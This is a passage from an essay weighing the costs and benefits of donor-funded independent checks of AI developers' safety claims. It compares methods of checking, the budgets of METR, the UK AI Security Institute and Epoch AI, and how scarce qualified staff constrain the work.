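| Sampling | Reruns a random tenth of them | 0.03 | $0.5 million | $0.6 million |
| Review of evidence | Reads the developer's data and reasoning, and asks questions | 0.15 | $0.6 million | $3 million |
| Independent method | Tests the claim in a different way | 0.5 | $4 million | $10 million |

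Full repetition looks poor here because the example assumes that the developer was honest and missed something. If the worry is that the developer made up its results, the value of *d* for repetition could be very high. The back-checks on factory chimneys in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements, and they worked because so many of the auditors' readings were false. Repetition can also expose results that depend on details nobody mentioned. Computer security papers used to claim better ways of finding bugs by feeding programs random input, but some of the results depended on the random starting point and on how the researchers counted bugs.

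Rerunning a sample of a developer's tests gives most of the benefit of repeating them all for much less money, because a coding mistake or an invented result will often show up in several tests. Sampling also keeps the developer from knowing which results a checker will rerun.

A review of evidence has the highest return per dollar in the table, and METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that a few weeks of questions can uncover real mistakes. But a review can't catch a fault that left no trace in the evidence, and it is weak against a company that lies. New tools could improve reviews. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes BenchRisk, a way of scoring the quality of a test. An auditor could use it to vouch for the quality of a developer's private tests without revealing them. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit think tank that Brundage cofounded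 to develop outside auditing. It plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become a large auditor.

The independent method has the largest total benefit, and it is the only kind that would have caught Volkswagen. It often makes sense to do the cheap review first, since reading the developer's evidence shows where it is weak and the expensive test can then concentrate there. If a donor can afford only one, a review suits a claim that rests on a long argument, and an independent test suits a claim that a product resists attack. Paying $4 million for full repetition is hard to justify unless somebody has a specific reason to distrust the results.

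### How small the checkers are

The imaginary $4 million check would have cost about half of what METR spent in 2024. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's tax filings, lists that spending as $8.2 million. METR raised $13.6 million that year, almost all of it from donations.

| Organisation | Money | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Spent $8.2 million in 2024 | Measuring AI agents and assessing developers |
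| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025–26, then a planned £60 million a year to 2029–30, with £120 million more announced in October 2026 | Government testing and research |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 | Tracking trends in AI and building tests |
| Anthropic | More than $12 billion in operating expenses last year | Everything the company does |

The British figures come from two announcements a year apart. DSIT (2025), the British government's science and technology department, planned the AI Security Institute's budget to maintain the institute's existing operations. In October 2026, after the summer's security incidents, the government promised an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If that covers the same four years, it raises the yearly budget by half. This fits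 the thermostat argument quite well, since the government promised the money soon after the warning signs. The extra money also makes *w* higher for the sort of tests the institute does, such as attacking a model's safeguards before release.

Donors have made large grants too. Epoch AI lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022. Nearly half of that came from the October 2026 grant, which is larger than everything METR raised in 2024. Most of Epoch's work measures the field as a whole and doesn't test particular companies' safety claims, although checkers use its data and tests. AVERI gets no more than half of its money from any one source. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, an AI insurance company and some non-executive employees of AI developers, whose gifts METR would refuse.

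The figure for Anthropic's total expenses comes from The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package*, a secondhand news report, so it is only a rough guide. Developers don't usually publish how much they spend on safety. METR's 2024 budget was less than 0.1% of Anthropic's total, and the British institute's planned £60 million a year is less than 1%.

The gap in size supports both sides of the argument. A company with expenses of $12 billion could easily pay for every check that donors now fund, so it seems odd for a charity to pay instead. But checkers this small are unlikely to have replaced much of a developer's own spending. If a developer spent even 1% of $12 billion on safety, or $120 million, an $8 million nonprofit would hardly affect its budget. Crowding out is more likely when donors offer a developer something specific that it was about to buy.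 Outsiders can't measure how often this happens without a breakdown of what developers spend on safety, which would cost developers very little to publish.

Actual checks have also cost much less than $4 million. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took about 27 person-weeks, or about $260,000 if a researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing and support. A check at that price could be a bargain even if its finding had only a small chance of changing an important decision. But these assessments are narrow, because $260,000 doesn't pay for enough people to examine a whole company.

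### Where the people come from

It is unclear whether independent checking is limited more by money or by a shortage of good people to hire. METR raised $5.4 million more than it spent in 2024, which could mean that it couldn't find enough good people. It may also have been sensibly building a reserve, since its reserves at the end of the year exactly equalled that surplus, so it seems to have started the year with none. METR says the two limits are connected. It needs people who could work at a developer, and developers' pay keeps rising, so its hiring depends on how much it can raise. Its highest-paid researcher earned about $244,000, according to that year's tax filing.

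A check therefore also takes its staff away from other work. In the earlier example, $4 million pays for eight researchers for a year at $500,000 each. Suppose five of them would otherwise have worked on safety at a developer. Donors who accept the case against funding commercial safety work have little reason to worry about losing that work, because by the same reasoning the developer would hire other people to do it.

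The other three might otherwise have done neglected research that companies won't fund. If each would have produced $1 million more value than they cost, losing that research cuts the check's net benefit from $6 million to $3 million. If all eight would have done such research, the check would have a net loss of $2 million. Two checks with the same price and the same chance of finding a fault can therefore differ greatly in value, depending on what the people hired would otherwise have done.

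The field is small enough that safety nonprofits hire from one another. METR lists 25 technical staff, including Ryan Greenblatt, who was at Redwood Research when he helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. His move may be a very good use of his time, but it strengthens one safety nonprofit and weakens another. AVERI launched with seven staff, including Brundage, who wrote that it could hire more people with more donations. A donor should ask where those people work now.

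If the number of qualified people is fixed in the short term, more money could simply raise their pay. Suppose 100 people can do this work and donors increase their spending on salaries from $30 million to $45 million. Everyone's pay rises by half, but the number of checks rises only if the higher pay attracts people from developers. Paying for training would help more, but many trainees would leave. If a donor trains 20 people at $100,000 each and 12 of them join developers, each of the 8 remaining checkers has cost $250,000. Some donors would count the 12 as a benefit too, since developers need people who understand testing.

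Rules that protect independence can make the shortage worse. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. This would address the problem of evaluators hoping for a job at the company they are assessing. But a year of waiting keeps a skilled person away from the work they know best, and small checkers would struggle to pay someone who isn't allowed to start. Donors could pay those salaries during the waiting period, perhaps in return for work on methods that any checker could use.

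Some checks don't need people whom developers want to hire. The engineers who drove the Volkswagens included three graduate students. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised mostly takes accountants, lawyers and investigators who know how to read records and interview staff. None of the four assessors in OpenAI's pilot is doing this work, and few of the people who could do it would otherwise be doing AI research that companies neglect, so a donor could pay for it without taking many people away from that research.
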